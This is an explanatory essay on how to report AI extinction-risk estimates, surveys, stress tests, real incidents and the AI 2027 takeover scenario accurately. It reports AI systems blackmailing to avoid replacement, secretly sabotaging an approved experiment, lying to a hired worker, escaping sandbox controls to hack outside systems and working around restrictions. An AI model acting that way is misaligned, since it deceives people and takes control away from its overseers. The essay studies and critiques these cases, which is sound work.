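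Geoffrey Hinton has described the danger from AI in both words and numbers. In 2023 he told an interviewer that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* gives the context, but its writer still couldn't tell whether Hinton thought the chance was above 1% or above 10%. In a later interview covered by Fortune, Hinton put the chance of a takeover at 10–20% and called that a "wild guess". IBTimes Australia reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and that nobody knows how to estimate it.

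The last two remarks are compatible. A person with no method for choosing between 5% and 20% can still reject one in a billion, because an estimate that low would require near-certainty about machines that nobody has built. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that no expert can justify choosing 10% over 3%, but it doesn't follow that every number is equally reasonable, or that leaving numbers out makes an opinion better founded.

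Speakers who give a number can also be held accountable for it. Harford cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many experts forecast so vaguely that nobody can tell whether they were right. If Hubinger changes his estimate to 30% next year, people will see that he has changed his mind and can ask why, but they wouldn't know if he had said "a serious risk" both times.

Axios points out that researchers and the public hear "a 10% chance of catastrophe" differently. Among researchers, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To most people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading about the evidence, since Boeing has decades of crash data, but it does convey how alarming it is for someone to sincerely believe there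 is a 10% chance that everyone will die, whether or not they measured it.

On balance, it is better to publish an estimate that somebody really holds, as long as readers learn that it is a personal judgement and what the reasons for it are. Gold's advice is right for speakers who would have to invent an estimate. Multiplying guessed probabilities for each step of a scenario does not make the result a measurement.

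### "High risk" and the climate scientists' vocabulary

On November 9, 2026, Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the transcript in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events, so any figure would be a subjective opinion. He defined a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with people unable to stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but didn't equate takeover with extinction.

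This is a much better verbal warning than "not inconceivable", because it gives a time period and defines the event, but it still doesn't specify how high "high" is. In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In the lecture he said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the actual chance was much lower because they won't do that.

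He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so the remark, taken literally, implies that a typical listener's lifetime risk of dying from AI is more than about 25%. "High risk" could mean 15% or much more, and Christiano's views may have changed since September.

Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumed building AI as fast as possible. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for a podcast, soon weakened that condition, describing the risk as perhaps 50% without "significant additional precautions". He then spoke of driving the risk down "from 50%", with no condition at all. Wiblin admires Christiano and wants people to act on the lectures, so hostility isn't the only cause of misquotation.

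Climate scientists give vague words fixed meanings. In reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The table shows the IPCC's main terms and some estimates about AI that would fall under them, though the estimates are for different events and periods.

| IPCC term | Probability | An AI estimate in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | |
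| Very likely | 90–100% | Yudkowsky's p(doom), above 95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Hendrycks's p(doom), above 80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Irving's p(doom), about 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Christiano in September, loss of control within three years, 15% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI experts in a 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100, 3% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters in the same tournament, 0.38% |

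Christiano's 15% is "unlikely" on this scale, although he might well call it a high risk. Both descriptions are fair, because likelihood words describe only the chance of an event, whereas "risk" usually takes the harm into account too. A 15% chance of rain is low, but a 15% chance that a parachute will fail is a high risk. Using only the IPCC's word makes the danger sound easy to dismiss, and using only "high risk" leaves readers to guess the probability. Writers can avoid both problems by giving the number alongside the word.

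In a 2014 study of readers in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's terms for likelihood to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers understood the terms better when the numerical range appeared in the sentence.

The IPCC has a second scale for how confident its authors are in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They normally use likelihood terms only when their confidence is high. Evidence about extinction from AI is limited and experts disagree, so a panel following these rules would probably report low confidence and give no likelihood. Campaigners who give a number can still use the second scale by adding a sentence such as "I have little confidence in this number, and new evidence could easily double or halve it."

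### Half of AI researchers

To avoid relying on one person's estimate, people often say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin helped make this claim famous in a New York Times essay in March 2023. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10% chance of a crash, and they wrote that the survey behind the claim had asked over 700 researchers.

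The claim about "half of AI researchers" comes from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 162 answered the one behind the claim, so "half" refers to about 81 people.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with researchers from six conferences and journals. The table shows the median answer, meaning that at least half of respondents gave that answer or a higher one. The number of people who answered is in brackets.

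| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | about 4,300 | about 20,000 |
| Replied | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5% (655) |

The missing replies are a bigger problem than the sample size of 162, which critics sometimes overemphasize. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the larger survey gave the same median. But most of the researchers contacted in 2022 didn't reply. If all of those who didn't reply would have answered less than 10%, the true share answering 10% or more would be about 9%. If they would all have answered 10% or more, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody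 knows how they would have answered.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In both surveys, the median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. But losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The popular claim uses the wording with the higher median.

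The 2022 survey questions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Harari and colleagues included the second half of that phrase, but many people who repeat the claim leave it out. The questions also had no time limit. Nolan compares the survey's 10% with Hubinger's figure and calls them close, but Hubinger was talking about extinction alone, within ten years. A researcher who expects any such disaster to come around 2150 could have answered 10% in the survey and still put Hubinger's risk near zero.

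The plane comparison assumes that the respondents know how the disaster would happen, as engineers know how planes crash. Most of these researchers build AI systems and don't study extinction. Shendruk quotes a caveat in the 2023 survey that subject experts often forecast badly. The survey's results on timing support that. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

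An accurate version of the popular line is that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who answered, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two-thirds of respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Davila Montenegro (2026) writes in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that the answers show serious concern and disagreement but aren't a measured rate of extinction.

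Newer evidence is more limited. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could agree with that. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks is in a good position to know, but he gave no count and described only one company. A new survey would be especially useful now, because the 2023 respondents answered long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

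### Experts against superforecasters

The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The participants forecast threats to humanity, debated in teams and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Specialists in general existential risk put it higher, at 4.75%. Shendruk reports that individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

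The two sides argued for months and hardly narrowed the gap, so they weren't simply unaware of each other's reasons. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, though mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Experts know more about AI, but people who already fear a disaster are more likely to choose a career studying it.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts that could already be scored and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. This is a good reason not to treat 0.38% as the neutral answer. But it isn't a reason to adopt the highest figure, because the institute found no sign that participants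 who feared extinction more had made better short-term forecasts.

Anyone who quotes the 0.38% estimate should also give its date, because the superforecasters made it before ChatGPT was released and might choose a different number today.

Tetlock, who helped to create the tournament, is now involved in a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They also forecast much smaller disasters, such as ones that kill a thousand people. Those forecasts will be easier to check, and their accuracy could show how far to trust the forecasts of larger disasters. The systems do not yet have a long forecasting record, and a billion deaths is a different event from extinction.

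### A sentence that gives readers enough

A sentence about the odds should name the event, the condition, the period, whose estimate it is and how widely opinions differ. Condition is the part that writers most often lose, as with Christiano's coin flip. Sometimes the speaker never gave one. Hubinger's post doesn't mention what safety measures or laws he expected, and a writer should report that instead of supplying a condition as Maxwell did. For an article, the result might be:

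In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. He didn't say what precautions he was assuming. In a 2022 tournament, the typical AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster at 0.38%.

A 30-second video has room for less, but it can keep the essentials:

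One senior researcher at Anthropic thinks there's more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. That's his own judgement, and he didn't say what precautions he was assuming. Other experts' guesses range from under 1% to over 90%.

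## Presenting experiments and incidents

Estimates of extinction risk rest on judgement, so people who warn about AI often cite more concrete examples of models that have already misbehaved. Some examples come from stress tests, experiments that put a model in an artificial situation designed to encourage misbehaviour. Others are incidents that nobody staged.

A single run of a stress test can prove that a behaviour is possible. Many runs give a rate, but only for that situation. Estimating the rate in everyday use also requires knowing how often the situation comes up. If a share s of real sessions resemble the test, and the model misbehaves in a share r of test runs, then the expected rate of misbehaviour in real sessions is about s × r. Suppose r is 96% and one session in a million resembles the test. The rate is then slightly under one in a million, which would mean 960 cases a day for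 a service with a billion daily sessions. Nobody knows s for the tests described here, and the calculation assumes that models behave the same way outside the laboratory.

An incident in ordinary use shows that a behaviour happens without anyone trying to produce it. Estimating how often it happens also requires a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### The blackmail experiments

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4, and in June it extended the work to 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the set-up. Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept being replaced or try blackmail.

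Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, which can be true only of these five, because VentureBeat reports rates as low as 65% among leading models.

The researchers had to revise the scenario repeatedly to get those numbers, as Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* When a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the team added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept removing options until blackmail was the best one left. Lynch wanted to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", and pointed out that the model could always have accepted its replacement.

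The team published the experiment's limits, writing that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer other ways out. In a further test, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. The team called that set-up "extremely contrived".

They argued that similar behaviour in different companies' models pointed to a deeper risk than one developer's mistake. Anthropic has since blamed Claude's behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the models may have behaved alike because their developers trained them on much the same text.

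David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of science advisers, called the study irresponsible in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* and said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times. That figure counts revisions of the scenario, not test runs, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in almost every run of the finished version. But Sacks has a point, because the blackmail rate in a scenario tuned to produce blackmail is a poor guide to the rate in scenarios that weren't. He went too far in calling blackmail "the only logical result", since GPT-4.1 did something else in a fifth of runs.

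Many retellings left out the fictional set-up. Transformer quotes the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", which mentions the threat of removal but not that the scenario was invented. A post pinned to ControlAI's feed said that AIs are "blackmailing engineers", which would lead readers to picture real engineers. In February 2026 NDTV presented the work as a new revelation that Claude had planned to murder an engineer. On Fox Business, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had burrowed into systems without authorisation, although in the blackmail test the researchers had given the models the emails.

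Writers can include an experiment's set-up in very few words. The subtitle of *Good Models, Bad Choices* explains that Anthropic "made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving", and only the word "fictional" needs to be added before "executives". A campaigner could write: "In a 2025 test that left them no better option, leading AI models usually tried to blackmail a fictional engineer." The date matters because Anthropic now says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, though a 2026 follow-up by Lynch and others refers more cautiously to "substantial progress".

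### Chimps, controls and loaded language

In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming by AI systems, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this for an invented phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing the right signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

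Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has similar faults: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated interpretation. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as hacking, but the study also counted unexpected moves, which might have been bad ones.

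Their most useful suggestion for communicators is to imagine the same experiment with a harmless story. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. The model might waver just as much between two desserts if its instructions favoured one and other information favoured the other. If it did, the shutdown result would be evidence of trouble with conflicting instructions, and a writer shouldn't present it as a survival instinct.

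Sacks took the paper as proof that researchers designed their tests to grab headlines, although Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better evidence because they take the risks seriously. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that the team had put the stress-test caveat "front-and-centre" and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame for misreadings. That is a fair defence of the study itself. But Lynch had wanted a shocking demonstration for the public, so the team could expect journalists to repeat the shocking part.

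Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research complained that his work had been grouped with weaker studies, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised the control in his study, which compared how a model behaved when it had reason to expect retraining and when it didn't. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, agreed that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but thought that quicker, rougher studies are still needed because models change so fast.

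The complaint about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues counted 137 uses of "pretending" and related words in one paper, and compared a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. One possible reply is that users only ever interact with the character. If a company's assistant would threaten people, describing its aims helps to predict what it will do, whatever the underlying model is like.

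Human-like wording may also affect readers less than critics fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read explanatory articles about AI, either with or without phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI or its effect on society. A separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers, and their views did shift. The experiment compared wording only in neutral articles read in a single sitting, so it can't rule out slower effects. Still, leaving out the words "in a test" probably misleads readers more than writing that a model "decided" something.

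Lynch's follow-up study, with a co-author from the UK institute, is a better example of reporting. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) states at the top that its cases "are not real-world incidents". In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

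Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately looked for failures, tailored the scenario to certain models, and ran too few trials to rank the models. Their method for calculating error bars supports the last warning, because it implies that a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could have a true rate as high as 16%, and that Gemini's could be anywhere from 34% to 74%. Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently elsewhere.

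### A drone and a hired worker

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. Willison (2023) preserved the society's summary of the talk, which described "one simulated test" in which a drone that had been rewarded in training for destroying missile sites attacked its human operator when the operator vetoed strikes.

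The story spread widely before the society added a correction on June 2. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted having misspoken and said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. According to The War Zone, Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The thought experiment does illustrate how a system could come to treat human control as an obstacle, but people shared this argument as if it were an observed event.

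The other story is more accurate. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The description Cox quoted in VICE begins "The model messages a TaskRabbit worker", which makes it sound as if GPT-4 came up with the plan itself.

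ARC Evals, which ran the test, later published a redacted transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*. Researchers had told the model to hire a human and supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card. A researcher did all the browsing on the model's instructions. When the model got stuck on a CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint to ask the worker.

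GPT-4, however, came up with the lie itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should make up an excuse and claimed to have a vision impairment. The CAPTCHA then timed out, so the attempt failed. An accurate retelling is that GPT-4 deceived a real person while carrying out a plan that humans had given it and helped it follow.

### How 2026 changed the evidence

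In 2025 critics could reasonably object that researchers had staged the most famous evidence. In 2026 Sacks said that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild". Lynch and colleagues describe a case that comes close, which no experimenter had arranged. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack to force the volunteer to change their mind.

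The July breach of Hugging Face was far more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The models were trying to complete tests of hacking skill, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools didn't work.

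OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and a fair account should include both facts. Fatimah's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, suggests a model with plans of its own. Sam Altman's phrase, "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", doesn't reveal that the models carried out the intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is more exact in saying that the techniques were familiar but the speed and autonomy were new.

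It later emerged that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI didn't disclose this because it thought the episode resembled ones it had already disclosed. Fortune (2026) also found that agents had hit one Vanderbilt University web page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases by the 16th, most of them from May or June. The list is growing partly because disclosure is increasing, so a writer shouldn't use it to show that misbehaviour is becoming more common.

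OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports 698 scheming incidents in about 180,000 transcripts that users shared on X (about 0.4%) and describes this as a nearly fivefold rise in six months. The same caution applies to these figures because people mostly share conversations that surprise them, and the number of people using agents was also growing.

Anthropic's incidents show why real damage isn't always evidence that a model defied its instructions. In evaluations built by an outside partner, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put it online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The models had reason to think these real consequences were fictional,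 the reverse of the situation in the blackmail tests.

A second Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes incidents that are harder to explain by a false briefing alone. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of this happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

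The institute behind *Lessons from a Chimp* disclosed in August that models had gained unauthorised access to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, during its own evaluations, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Some of the evidence now comes from real incidents, in which agents broke through barriers that their developers built to contain them and harmed outsiders. This makes it more likely that a more capable system would also get past its controls. But the known damage was limited, and Anthropic could stop all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the problem, so the incidents don't by themselves establish that AI will kill everyone.

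### Facts that every retelling needs

Anyone who retells an experiment or incident should say who set the situation up, what people told the model, how often the behaviour happened and what harm followed.

| Case | Who set it up | What people told the model | How often | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Researchers who closed off harmless options | It worked for a company that planned to replace it | 79–96% of runs for five models | None, since the victim was fictional |
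| GPT-4 and the worker | Researchers who also did the browsing | To hire a human to open an account | One published run | A lie to a real worker |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, in hacking tests with reduced safeguards | To complete the tests | One breach, over several days | Break-ins at two companies |
| Claude online by mistake, 2026 | An outside partner that built evaluations for Anthropic | It was in a simulation with no internet | Four models, in a search of 481 million transcripts | Attacks on real systems |

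An account of an incident should describe the harm, even when it is small. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Readers should also learn that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the mistake "unacceptable".

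## Using scenarios and fiction

Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach show only what AI systems have done so far. To show how a breach like that could grow into a catastrophe, a writer has to describe events that haven't happened. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes such a story, but the most detailed and most criticised is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

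### What a story can show

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems do nearly all its coding, and China steals a copy of the best one. The systems keep improving themselves, and by the end of the year they are far better than any human at every mental task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI builds up a robot economy and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company aligns its AI just in time.

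In AXRP's podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, complains that people often talk about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A storyteller has to decide who gives the AI its factories, a detail that a general argument about AI seizing resources can leave out. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments hand them over because each is afraid of falling behind the other. A reader who finds that unbelievable can dispute that specific event.

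The authors also found gaps in the story by writing it. They spent a while trying to write a happy ending in which aligning the AI takes longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. This showed them how much their happy ending depended on luck, though it isn't evidence about what governments will do. Lifland's interviewer found another gap by asking why a superintelligence would wait two years before killing anyone. Lifland answered that it would want to be sure it could survive without people, then admitted that the authors hadn't thought much about the timing.

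### Why detail misleads

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher odds. That can't be right, because the first question covered a break with or without an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

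A scenario with many steps, like an argument with many premises, can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. If the steps are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related. But several different scenarios can end in the same disaster, and the probability of the disaster includes all of them.

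| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| One story, five independent steps at 80% each | 33% |
| One story, first step 80%, each later step 95% once the earlier ones have happened | 65% |
| One story, five steps at 80% that all happen or all fail together | 80% |
| Same ending by at least one of three independent stories, each 33% likely | 70% |
| The same three stories, if all of them need the same first step | 64% |

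A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and gets a tiny number has estimated the chance of that particular story, which is much smaller than the chance of extinction from AI by any route. A reader who finds the story gripping can make the opposite mistake and treat a plausible plot as a probable one. Lifland told AXRP that the goals the authors gave their AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. A reader who trusts the authors and accepts everything up to the takeover should therefore consider the ending only about half as likely as the takeover.

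A scenario built from the most likely event at every point can be more likely than any other single story and still be unlike most of the futures we could get. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any single month, most likely nothing does, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few strange events, though each one he added would have given critics something else to call absurd.

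### Where the date came from

The date in *AI 2027* came before the graphs and simulations in its appendices, though a reader could easily assume that the authors calculated the date and then wrote the story around it. When work began in early 2024, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2027. Lifland says the later timeline model mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

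The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks and finds how long the tasks can get before an AI fails too often. This length is the AI's time horizon. In early 2025, the best AI systems had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

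The forecasters extended this trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. They disagreed widely about how long that was, with one choosing six weeks and Lifland choosing ten years. They gave roughly equal weight to two curves. In one, the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In the other, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one. They then shortened the resulting timeline, because better AI should speed up AI research.

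The authors preferred the other method, which starts by guessing when AI will match the best humans on a set of research tasks. It then adds an estimate of the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work at an AI company.

### A physicist checks the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long review of the model. The accelerating curve, titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, reaches infinity after a fixed time:

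4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

This calculation doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so it implies that even an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would become infinitely capable within 45 months. titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Both fitted well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

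Lifland and colleagues' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since a weaker AI is further from the stage at which progress gets easy. They still expect acceleration, because an AI better than people at everything would have no limit on the length of task it could do, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it gives little help in working out when, and the forecast date depends on that. They agree with titotal that many different curves fit the data.

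They also conceded some plain errors. One bug implied that AI research in 2022 had gone much more slowly than it would have with no AI help, and fixing it moved the forecast back by about nine months. The corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few the forecasters made themselves, moved the middle estimate under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

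The forecast moved by more than two years when two outsiders read the code, so it was never precise. But 30% is still a high chance for something so important, so the broader warning that it might happen soon holds after the corrections.

A graph in *AI 2027* is harder to excuse. It showed a smooth curve rising through past results to a superhuman coder in 2027. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model hadn't produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough idea. Meanwhile, two of its authors had plotted new results on versions of the curve and posted them as weak evidence for their forecast. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter who worked on *AI 2027* says its makers tried to make it compelling only if its claims were true. That is an excellent standard, but this graph failed it, because it would have looked just as convincing whatever the model's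 results had been.

(titotal made a mistake too, and apologised for calling part of the appendix a falsehood after finding the supposedly missing figure in one of its tables.)

### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), when the story came out Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance that AI would match top experts at almost everything by 2028, and Lifland saw the same chance by 2031. By January 2026 those dates had moved later, to December 2030 and January 2035. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's dates for automated coding more than a year earlier, and the dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

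In February 2026 the AI 2027 team graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the pace in the story. The team had expected a score of 85% on a standard coding test by the middle of the year, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The team had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

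The overall score depends on the averaging method. Taking the predictions individually instead of by category gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for time horizons also depends on which curve is used for comparison. They were slightly ahead of a typical run of the model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the faulty graph.

By August the authors estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, adds that at 75% of that speed, companies would automate coding in mid-2027. Among the events, the story's worst miss was its prediction that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort, which hadn't happened. Security at AI companies also looked weaker than in the story.

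The authors chose the measures and did the marking, so someone else should repeat the assessment. Still, this is a good record for a story about such a fast-moving subject, and better than titotal's review would suggest. But it covers only the early chapters. The theft, the runaway improvement and the takeover all come in 2027 or later. The part that warns of extinction comes after April 2027, where the AI Futures Project starts its role-playing version of the story because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

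### The title and the video

Whether AI 2027 should have had that year in its title is still an open question. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the next few decades considers 2027 the most likely year but also thinks it is probably wrong.

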